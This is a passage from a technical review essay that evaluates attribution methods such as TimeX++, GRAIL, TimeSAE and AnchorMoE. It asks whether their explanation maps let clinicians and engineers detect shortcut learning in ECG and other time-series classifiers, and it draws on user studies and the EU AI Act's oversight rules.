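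The artificial datasets provide better evidence because their designers knew which patterns determined the class. In one, the classes differ in their combination of rising and falling stretches. TimeX++ had an AUPRC of 0.847 on it, compared with 0.712 for TimeX and 0.576 for Integrated Gradients, but it recovered only 41% of the relevant points when averaged over all thresholds. Liu and colleagues consider precision more valuable than recall here because the signal is redundant.

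Another dataset, FreqShapes, has spikes that point up or down and recur every 10 or 17 steps. TimeX++ scored 0.891, but the answer key marks only the positions of the spikes. A map could match the key perfectly without showing that the spacing between the spikes matters.

### Replacing a stretch with a realistic one

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) say in *GRAIL* that the choice of replacement for a removed stretch is the explanation. Their method divides a heartbeat into the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and the background, and describes each region by a few features, such as its level, trend, scale and peak.

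GRAIL removes a feature by drawing a substitute value from a reference group, by default normal recordings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of random curves, then generates a new stretch that fits the substitute value, the features still present and the edges of the region. To remove the QRS complex of a patient with thickened heart muscle, for example, GRAIL replaces it with a normal-looking one instead of a flat line. It averages the classifier's output over such versions and divides the credit among the features using Owen values, a form of Shapley value that treats the features of one region as a block.

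Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with twelve other methods. They scored each method by the rank correlation between the importance it assigns to each part of the input and the change in the classifier's output when that part is removed. They calculated this score both with GRAIL's realistic removal and with a cruder removal that they call neutral. The table shows GRAIL's results when it was given the regions, next to the best result among the other methods.

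| Data | GRAIL, realistic removal | Best other, realistic removal | GRAIL, neutral removal | Best other, neutral removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Artificial, with extra fixed inputs | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| Single-lead ECG | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| ECG with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| FordA (industrial sensor) | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
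| Wafer (industrial sensor) | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL performs best on every dataset when the test removes evidence the same way GRAIL does. When the test uses a neutral removal instead, at least one other method outperforms GRAIL on every dataset, and eight of the twelve do on the single-lead ECGs. The paper nevertheless states that GRAIL still performs best on real data under the neutral removal.

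The neutral removal is also biased, because many of the other methods calculate their scores in a similar way, by inserting averages or similar fillers. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test" and report both columns for that reason. Comparing the columns shows how strongly the result depends on the removal, but not which map better describes how the classifier treats real recordings.

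The case for GRAIL depends on its replacements being realistic, and the evidence that they are is mixed. The researchers checked whether real values fell within the generator's predicted ranges as often as they should, and found that its uncertainty was badly calibrated, even on the data where GRAIL scored best. They conclude that a good faithfulness score is weaker evidence of a good generator than it appears.

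A realistic replacement can also hide a shortcut. Suppose an engineer uses GRAIL on the heart classifier that relies on the jolt. If the substitute values come from healthy patients, few of whom were recorded at the cardiac centre, they will usually lack the jolt and the output will fall. But the engineer can also use GRAIL to draw the values from patients with the same diagnosis. Most of those recordings contain the jolt, so a good generator would reproduce it, the output would barely change, and the jolt would get a low score.

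GRAIL repairs one kind of omission. A classifier may receive facts such as the patient's age along with the recording, and a map of the recording alone cannot show how much those facts matter. GRAIL scores them on the same scale as parts of the recording. In 40 explanations of a classifier for thickened heart muscle, age had an average absolute score of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex and 0.24 for sex. Age ranked first in 62.5% of the explanations. The classifier's reliance on age need not be a shortcut, since cardiologists also consider age when they judge QRS voltage.

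The method also gives each region a separate residual score for whatever its named features do not describe. If level, trend, scale and peak do not describe the jolt, a high residual score could show the engineer that the classifier uses something else in that region. GRAIL would be less help with the ST segment raised by the filter, since it would show only that the level matters.

### Explaining a series by learned patterns

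A method that scores a whole wave as a single unit does not spread its credit over hundreds of time steps. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, use a sparse autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns a set of recurring patterns from the data. The encoder converts a series into a list of pattern strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the series from that list:

$$c = \sigma(Mx + b), \qquad \tilde{x} = g(c)$$

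Each row of $M$ describes one pattern, $b$ is a learned adjustment, and the function $\sigma$ sets each pattern's strength to zero unless it exceeds that pattern's threshold. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active patterns. It also requires the classifier or forecasting model to give nearly the same output for the rebuilt series as for the original, which makes the autoencoder less likely to drop a faint pattern that the model uses. TimeSAE needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models that a company offers through an online interface.

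Oublal and colleagues define faithfulness as the ability to reflect the model's reasoning, and they equate this with predicting its output from the explanation. But an explanation can predict the output without reflecting the reasoning. If the jolt and a raised ST segment always occur together in the data, an explanation that includes only the ST segment predicts the classifier's output perfectly, even if the classifier uses only the jolt. To detect this error, someone has to change one feature without changing the other.

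The TimeSAE paper argues for this kind of causal evidence and includes a theorem about it. Suppose changing one pattern truly raises the output by 0.5 and changing another raises it by 0.3. If the errors in TimeSAE's estimates total less than 0.1, half the difference between the two effects, the estimates must rank the changes correctly. The theorem is correct but limited, because it assumes that the estimates are already close to the true effects.

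To test TimeSAE on FreqShapes, the researchers made 200 changes to the factors that had generated the series and compared the real effects on the model's output with TimeSAE's estimates. The rank correlation was 0.94. This is good evidence that the learned patterns can predict the effects of interventions, at least where researchers know the factors and can vary them separately. In ordinary hospital data, researchers can't vary a factor they haven't noticed, such as a jolt.

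Oublal and colleagues also tested whether explanations still work when the data change. They trained TimeSAE on one set of electricity transformer readings, ETTh1, and applied it to another, ETTh2. The removal score in the table is the squared change in the model's output after removing the patterns or points that the explanation ranks as relevant. Higher is better for both measures.

| Method | AUPRC, ETTh1 | AUPRC, ETTh2 | Removal score, ETTh1 | Removal score, ETTh2 |
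|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.418 | 0.388 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| TimeX | 0.702 | 0.611 | 1.71 | 1.66 |
| TimeX++ | 0.719 | 0.628 | 1.78 | 1.73 |
| TimeSAE | 0.741 | 0.641 | 2.12 | 2.09 |

TimeSAE had the best scores on both datasets. The paper's claim that it deteriorated markedly less than the other methods is true only of the removal score. Its AUPRC fell by 0.100, slightly more than the 0.091 of TimeX and TimeX++. Its lead over TimeX++ on the new data was 0.013, smaller than the standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. TimeSAE also led in transfers from weather to electricity data and from one collection of movement recordings to another, again by small margins in AUPRC.

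Two details weaken the comparison further. The paper reports two different AUPRCs for TimeX on ETTh1, 0.702 in one table and 0.416 in another. TimeSAE also removes patterns with its own decoder, which gives it the same advantage that GRAIL has under realistic removal. The removal score compares the output for the original series with the output for a rebuilt one, so rebuilding errors can raise the score even if the removed patterns did not matter.

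These tests show that the explanation method still works on unfamiliar data. Someone checking a classifier before it moves to a new hospital also needs to know whether the method would reveal that the model depends on something peculiar to the old data, and the tests do not show this.

The learned patterns also need to be linked to concepts that people understand. Oublal and colleagues do this by collecting examples with and without a known concept, then training a classifier on the pattern strengths to tell the two groups apart. An engineer could do this for P waves, but there are no labelled examples of an unknown shortcut, so the engineer would have to recognise it from the shape of an unnamed pattern.

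### A classifier built to be read

All these methods explain a model from outside. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, instead build a classifier that calculates its explanation along with its prediction. It cuts a series into short segments and sends each one to a few of several small networks, called experts. Each segment $p$ contributes an amount $A_{p,c}$ to the score of class $c$, and the class score is exactly the sum:

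$$u_c = \sum_p A_{p,c}$$

This readability did not reduce accuracy in the reported tests. On 18 public datasets, AnchorMoE had an average accuracy rank of 1.42 among ten classifiers, compared with 4.39 for the runner-up.

The sum is exact, but the contributions are not independent. The model compares each segment with the average of all segments and weights each contribution by the segment's share of the total reliability. Suppose two segments have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their unweighted scores for a class are 2 and −1. Their contributions are 1.6 and −0.2, so the class score is 1.4. If the second segment were removed, the first would receive all the weight. Ignoring the change in the average, the class score would then rise to 2, rather than to the 1.6 obtained by subtracting the second contribution. The explanation therefore shows how the model added up its score for this series,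 but not how the score would change if a segment were missing.

Each segment also covers all the channels at once. For a twelve-lead ECG, the contributions would show when the evidence occurred but not in which lead. Because AnchorMoE doesn't score individual channels, it avoids the confusion between channels that Ismail and colleagues found. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the additive form limits how well the model captures interactions between segments.

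The AnchorMoE paper acknowledges that a faithful explanation can highlight noise if the model relies on it. Its test for this used artificial series with two short patterns that determine the class and either one or three conspicuous distractors. With one distractor, AnchorMoE's AUPRC was 0.799, compared with 0.734 for Integrated Gradients, the best of the post-hoc methods, and 0.392 for random scores. With three distractors, it was 0.746 against 0.657.

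These distractors are unrelated to the label, so using them doesn't help a classifier. The test shows that AnchorMoE is fairly good at keeping irrelevant events out of its explanation. A shortcut is harder to keep out, because it helps an interpretable model predict the labels during training, as it would any other model.

Two further datasets come closer to containing a shortcut. In these series, the last channel has a weak shift in level that depends on the class, but the answer key counts only the short patterns as evidence. If a classifier used the shift, a method that correctly revealed this would lose points, even though an auditor would want to know about it. AnchorMoE had its largest lead on one of these datasets, with an AUPRC of 0.584 against 0.353 for the next-best method. It may have ignored the shift, or used it without showing this clearly. Removing the shift from the test series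 and measuring the change in the output would show which.

### Shortcuts that the reader does not know about

None of the main experiments with TimeX++, GRAIL, TimeSAE or AnchorMoE tests whether people can find a shortcut they did not already know about. The researchers compare maps with positions marked in advance, or measure how the output changes when they remove the highest-ranked parts. Menadjiev and colleagues name a study with expert users as their next step.

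GRAIL's result about age comes closest to a discovery, because nobody had planted the classifier's dependence on age. But age was a labelled input, and the researchers had included it to see how much the classifier relied on it. The language models in the study by Varam and colleagues did find unnamed artefacts, but not by reading an attribution map.

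## What an overseer can conclude from a map

A hospital that has to approve the heart classifier might ask a cardiologist to look at its attribution maps and reject it if they show a shortcut. This plan rests on four premises:

1. The map shows everything the model uses.
2. The map shows nothing that the model does not use.
3. The reader can tell a shortcut from a real sign of disease.
4. The reader acts on what the map shows.

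The hospital catches a shortcut only if the map shows it, the cardiologist recognizes that it isn't a sign of disease, and the cardiologist then rejects the classifier. If each of these steps goes right 80% of the time, the hospital catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of shortcuts. False highlights can also lead the cardiologist to reject a sound classifier.

Supporters of using explanations for oversight can reply that the premises need not always hold. A check that catches half of all shortcuts is better than none, as long as nobody treats a map that shows no shortcut as proof that the model is sound. The check's usefulness therefore depends on how often each premise fails.

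### Normal models and models with a measured shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim tested the first two premises on images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (ICLR 2022). They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

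They then measured how much each model relied on the artefact. If $c$ is the artefact, $j$ the class that had it in training, and $f(x)$ the class that the model predicts for image $x$, the spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c \text{ added}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a model classifies 100 untagged X-rays into age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag moves 90 of them into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for an artefact, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class. This score measures reliance on an artefact more directly than the method of Zhou and colleagues, who inferred reliance from accuracy.

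To compare maps, they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and usually far below 0.1 for random ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They defined three measures:

- **Known shortcut:** how closely the spurious model's map of an image with the artefact resembles an ideal map that marks only the artefact. It should be high.
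- **Cause for concern:** how closely the spurious model's map of an image without the artefact resembles the normal model's map of the same image. This imitates an engineer who doesn't know about the artefact and sees only clean images. If the value is high, nothing in the map would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm:** how closely the two models' maps resemble each other when the image contains the artefact. If the value is high, the map may suggest a shortcut that the normal model does not have. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one.

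The table gives the results for the hospital tag.

| Images | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Known shortcut | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
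| | Cause for concern | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | False alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| | False alarm, ideal map | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Known shortcut | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | Cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| | False alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| | False alarm, ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

When an image contains the tag, the maps generally mark it if the model relies on it, but they also tend to mark it if the model does not. On the dog photographs, gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). An auditor who sees a bright tag on such a map therefore learns very little about whether the model relies on it.

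These false alarms may be less serious than they appear. The ideal map is blank except at the tag, so any map with few high scores will resemble it to some extent. A normal model may also react slightly to the tag without changing its answer, in which case a map that marks the tag is faithful. The network that Bolaños and colleagues trained without added coughs may have reacted to a cough this way.

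The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag, yet on their scale a value of 0.37 means that the two models' maps differ considerably, and only Guided Backpropagation produced maps that were much alike. But an engineer with a single model has no second map to compare. Even with a second map, the engineer would need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ.

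The methods failed on the blurred backgrounds even when the researchers knew what to look for. The known-shortcut values ranged from 0.13 to 0.21 on the hand X-rays and did not exceed 0.35 on any dataset, although adding the blur changed most of the models' answers. The size of this failure is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

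All of this concerns images. Adebayo and colleagues say it is "unclear if our findings will generalize" to other kinds of data, and they give time series as an example.

### The first two premises in time series

Neither a blurred background in an image nor a hum in a recording is confined to a small part of the input. Kechris and colleagues describe this problem for their network, which estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Integrated Gradients scores individual time points, but each one contains both the pulse and interference from arm movements, so a high score doesn't show which of the two the network is using.

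Adding a frequency map solved the problem for the heart-rate network, but some patterns, such as the delay between two waves, are hard to find even with both maps.

The display can also leave out information. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, built a system that helps specialists find brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. For each disruption the network predicts, the screen shows DeepLIFT scores for only the ten most important channels over a 60-second window. It hides negative scores and any below a threshold. These choices are sensible for a busy reader, but evidence against the prediction never appears on the screen.

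Attribution maps can falsely highlight parts of a signal. Wagner and colleagues trained networks to predict simple quantities from heart recordings, such as the height of the P wave or the T wave. Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the largest share of their scores to the R peak, the tall spike in the QRS complex, even when the task did not directly involve it. Of the four methods, only the plain gradient put its highest scores around the right segment in all six experiments.

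Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a network might use the R peak to find its place in the beat. If so, the scores are faithful, but a reader who did not know the task would probably think the network measures the R peak. An engineer could test whether it does by changing only the peak's height and seeing if the predicted P wave changes.

*From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) summarises a larger test, in which Arends and colleagues applied 12 attribution methods to ECG classifiers and computed more than 1.5 million maps. They checked whether the methods agreed with one another and with themselves, whether the maps depended on the network's weights, and how they responded to perturbation. They concluded that the methods have limited reliability and that people should use them cautiously where the stakes are high.

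### Whether the reader recognises a shortcut

Readers can interpret a map best when the inputs have names. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many hospital variables. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor. A doctor with no training in machine learning can see that this prediction could fail if visiting habits change.

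Part of a waveform has no such label. The expert on the metal press recognised the marked regions as a problem because the physics of the press explained why they varied with speed. Doctors often lack a comparable explanation, as Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) found in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*. They trained a network on PTB-XL to predict a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors cannot do. The network was 74% accurate on the test recordings. Two practising physicians then examined its GradCAM maps.

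Neither physician could find a waveform feature that consistently matched the marked areas. They had expected the map to mark the same part of every QRS complex, but it usually didn't. They suspected that the network was reacting to noise, and their confidence in it fell. They also noticed that most maps for women were almost entirely dark. They guessed that the network detected male patterns and predicted "female" when it found none, much as the networks of Zhou and colleagues may have done when a watermark was missing.

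The study had only two readers, neither of them a heart specialist, so it cannot show how cardiologists would respond to better maps. It does show that some readers become suspicious when a map makes no sense, and these two physicians may have been right to lose confidence.

Other papers find a reason why a puzzling map makes sense. *GARLIC* (2026) presents a model for time series from intensive care. For healthy patients, the model's attributions highlight some stable, normal values. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear why these time points stand out over similar ones, but still calls the attributions reasonable and clinically meaningful, because stable values are evidence against deterioration. That explanation would fit almost any highlighted point in a healthy patient's record, so it is weak evidence about the model.

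*GARLIC* proposes a training penalty for assigning high importance to normal values, to make the attributions more consistent with clinical knowledge. This might improve the model, but it could also just teach it to produce the maps that doctors expect, which would make problems harder for a reader to notice.

Adebayo and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge matters. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

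| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led uninformed participants to reject the spurious models conclusively. Among informed participants, only those with concept scores did. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on something the user defines with example images, such as a hospital tag. Each score is labelled with its concept, so the reader doesn't have to recognise the tag on a map, but someone must first have thought of testing for it.

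The attribution maps had some benefit. Uninformed participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. The maps made people more hesitant. This hesitancy would be useful if the hospital's next step were further tests, but it would not have stopped a hospital that needed a clear yes or no.

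There are few comparable studies of time series. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of explanations that show what changes to a series would alter the prediction, finds that most research has focused on algorithms instead of human factors. Researchers who test people often have to make the task easier first. *INSIGHTS* (2026) describes a study of students that began with a lesson in reading the plots. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) left two datasets out of its user study because the important features of each class were too hard to distinguish. Such studies probably overestimate how well people read maps of difficult recordings.

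### Whether the reader acts on it

The clearest test of the last premise, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, used chest X-rays rather than time series. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the clinicians first judged two cases without AI to establish their baseline, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

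University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. One biased model tended to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps marked signs of age, such as low bone density, well away from the lungs.

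In this study the maps roughly met the first two premises, and oversight still failed. The experiment does not show whether the clinicians overlooked the strange highlights, misunderstood them, or noticed them and followed the prediction anyway. They were judging written cases, and a doctor responsible for a real patient might look more carefully. But the bias was also much cruder than a slightly raised ST segment, and so probably easier to notice.

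Later imaging studies suggest that maps add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

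Experts examine maps critically. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers disagreed with the heatmaps 45.8% of the time and agreed perfectly only 22.2% of the time. But a radiographer who thinks a heatmap marks the wrong place can't tell whether the model relied on that area or the attribution method made a mistake.

Some studies report that explanations improve decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one, but it acknowledges that all the advice in its test was correct, so anything that made participants agree with the system more often would have improved their accuracy. Such a test cannot distinguish good oversight from deference.

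People may also follow explanations that mislead them. In *XForecast* (2024), participants drew forecasts for 20 time series, first without an explanation and then with a written one. Explanations that scored as useful on the paper's measures improved accuracy by 5%, and the others reduced it by 11%.

The best evidence in favour of maps for time series comes from the sleep study by Kraft and colleagues. Eight professionals each marked the disruptions in about twelve hours of recordings. They worked alone, with the network's predictions, or with predictions and explanations, and they received this help either from the start or only after finishing their own scoring. When the help came afterwards, as a quality check, predictions with explanations improved the detection of individual events by a median of about 30% over predictions alone. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with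 few or no changes.

The explanations in that study also included the network's confidence and its decision threshold, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the attribution scores. The comparison with unaided experts used the same clinical standard that the network had learned from, which favours anyone who follows the network. The study shows that explanations can help people use a fairly good model, but it did not test a deliberately faulty one, so it is unknown whether explanations would help people recognise a bad model.

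Checking afterwards is still worth copying, because a specialist who has already marked the recording can compare their own judgement with the network's. Kraft and colleagues cite an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think. However, scoring took longer with explanations and with the later check, and most participants preferred to have help from the start.

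Surveys of trust provide little evidence about whether attribution maps hide information or show spurious correlations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP scores increased their trust in a heartbeat classifier. More trust is an improvement only if the classifier is reliable. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* points out that a stable, plausible explanation does not show that the prediction is sound. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about ECG software, the 23 clinicians valued explanations but did not consider them essential if the system was accurate.

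### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee such a system to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods. Overseers must also be able to detect anomalies, remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, and disregard or override its output. All these duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

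Article 14 does not mention attribution maps or specify how faithful an interpretation tool has to be. A company could supply heatmaps with its heart classifier and cite them as an aid to interpretation. But if the maps omitted the jolt, they would not help overseers detect that anomaly. If the maps only made doctors more confident, they would encourage the over-reliance that the Article warns about.

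The duty does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, after the 2026 amendments it begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A heart classifier sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out that month and that the others were still in development. A hospital therefore has to judge from evidence whether a map is good enough for oversight.

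The US Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance calling on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The University of Michigan presents the X-ray study as evidence that this approach isn't safe, because the clinicians saw the faulty reasoning and did not catch it.

### Treating the map as a hypothesis

A map can still change an overseer's estimate of how likely a classifier is to rely on a shortcut. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 100 classifiers rely on a shortcut. Maps reveal it in 12 of those 20, but also wrongly suggest a shortcut in 24 of the other 80. The table shows what the hospital would then know.

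| Map | Relies on a shortcut | Sound | Chance of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| Looks clean | 8 | 56 | 12.5% |

The chance was 20% before anyone looked at a map. A suspicious map raises it to 33%, which is enough to justify investigating the classifier but not rejecting it. A clean map lowers it to 12.5%, which is still too high to approve the classifier if a missed infarction can kill a patient.

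Maps are therefore best used to suggest something to test. If the heart classifier's maps mark the first tenth of a second, the engineers can test whether the jolt raises the infarction score. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for inputs that contain the suspected artefact and for the output class it correlates with, which here means recordings with the jolt and the infarction output. Maps of recordings from other hospitals might not reveal the jolt's effect.

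The most direct test is to alter the input. The engineers can insert the jolt into recordings that the classifier labels healthy and count how many it then labels as infarctions, which gives the spurious score. They can also replace the jolt with an ordinary stretch of signal in recordings from the cardiac centre. As in a perturbation test, they should try more than one replacement.

This test also works when the map is right but the reader may misinterpret it, as with the raised ST segment. The engineers can apply the cardiac centre's filter to healthy recordings from elsewhere and see whether the infarction score rises. Someone who knows how the recorders differ has to suggest testing the filter.

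The engineers should also test the classifier on clean data, in which the jolt no longer indicates the diagnosis. They need data from healthy patients at the cardiac centre and from patients with infarctions at other hospitals. A fall in accuracy on clean data can reveal a problem that nobody suspected, even if its cause is unknown. This is valuable because techniques for detecting biases often require people to know the bias in advance, as *Mask of Truth* notes about medical images.

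The engineers can test how far to trust a clean map by planting shortcuts, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. The test should include the person who will read the maps. The engineers could train ten networks with various planted shortcuts and ten without, then give the cardiologist the maps without saying which are which. If the cardiologist rejects nine of the faulty networks and one of the sound ones, the maps are a useful check for shortcuts of those kinds. If the cardiologist rejects five of each, the maps are no better than guessing, even if they look sensible.
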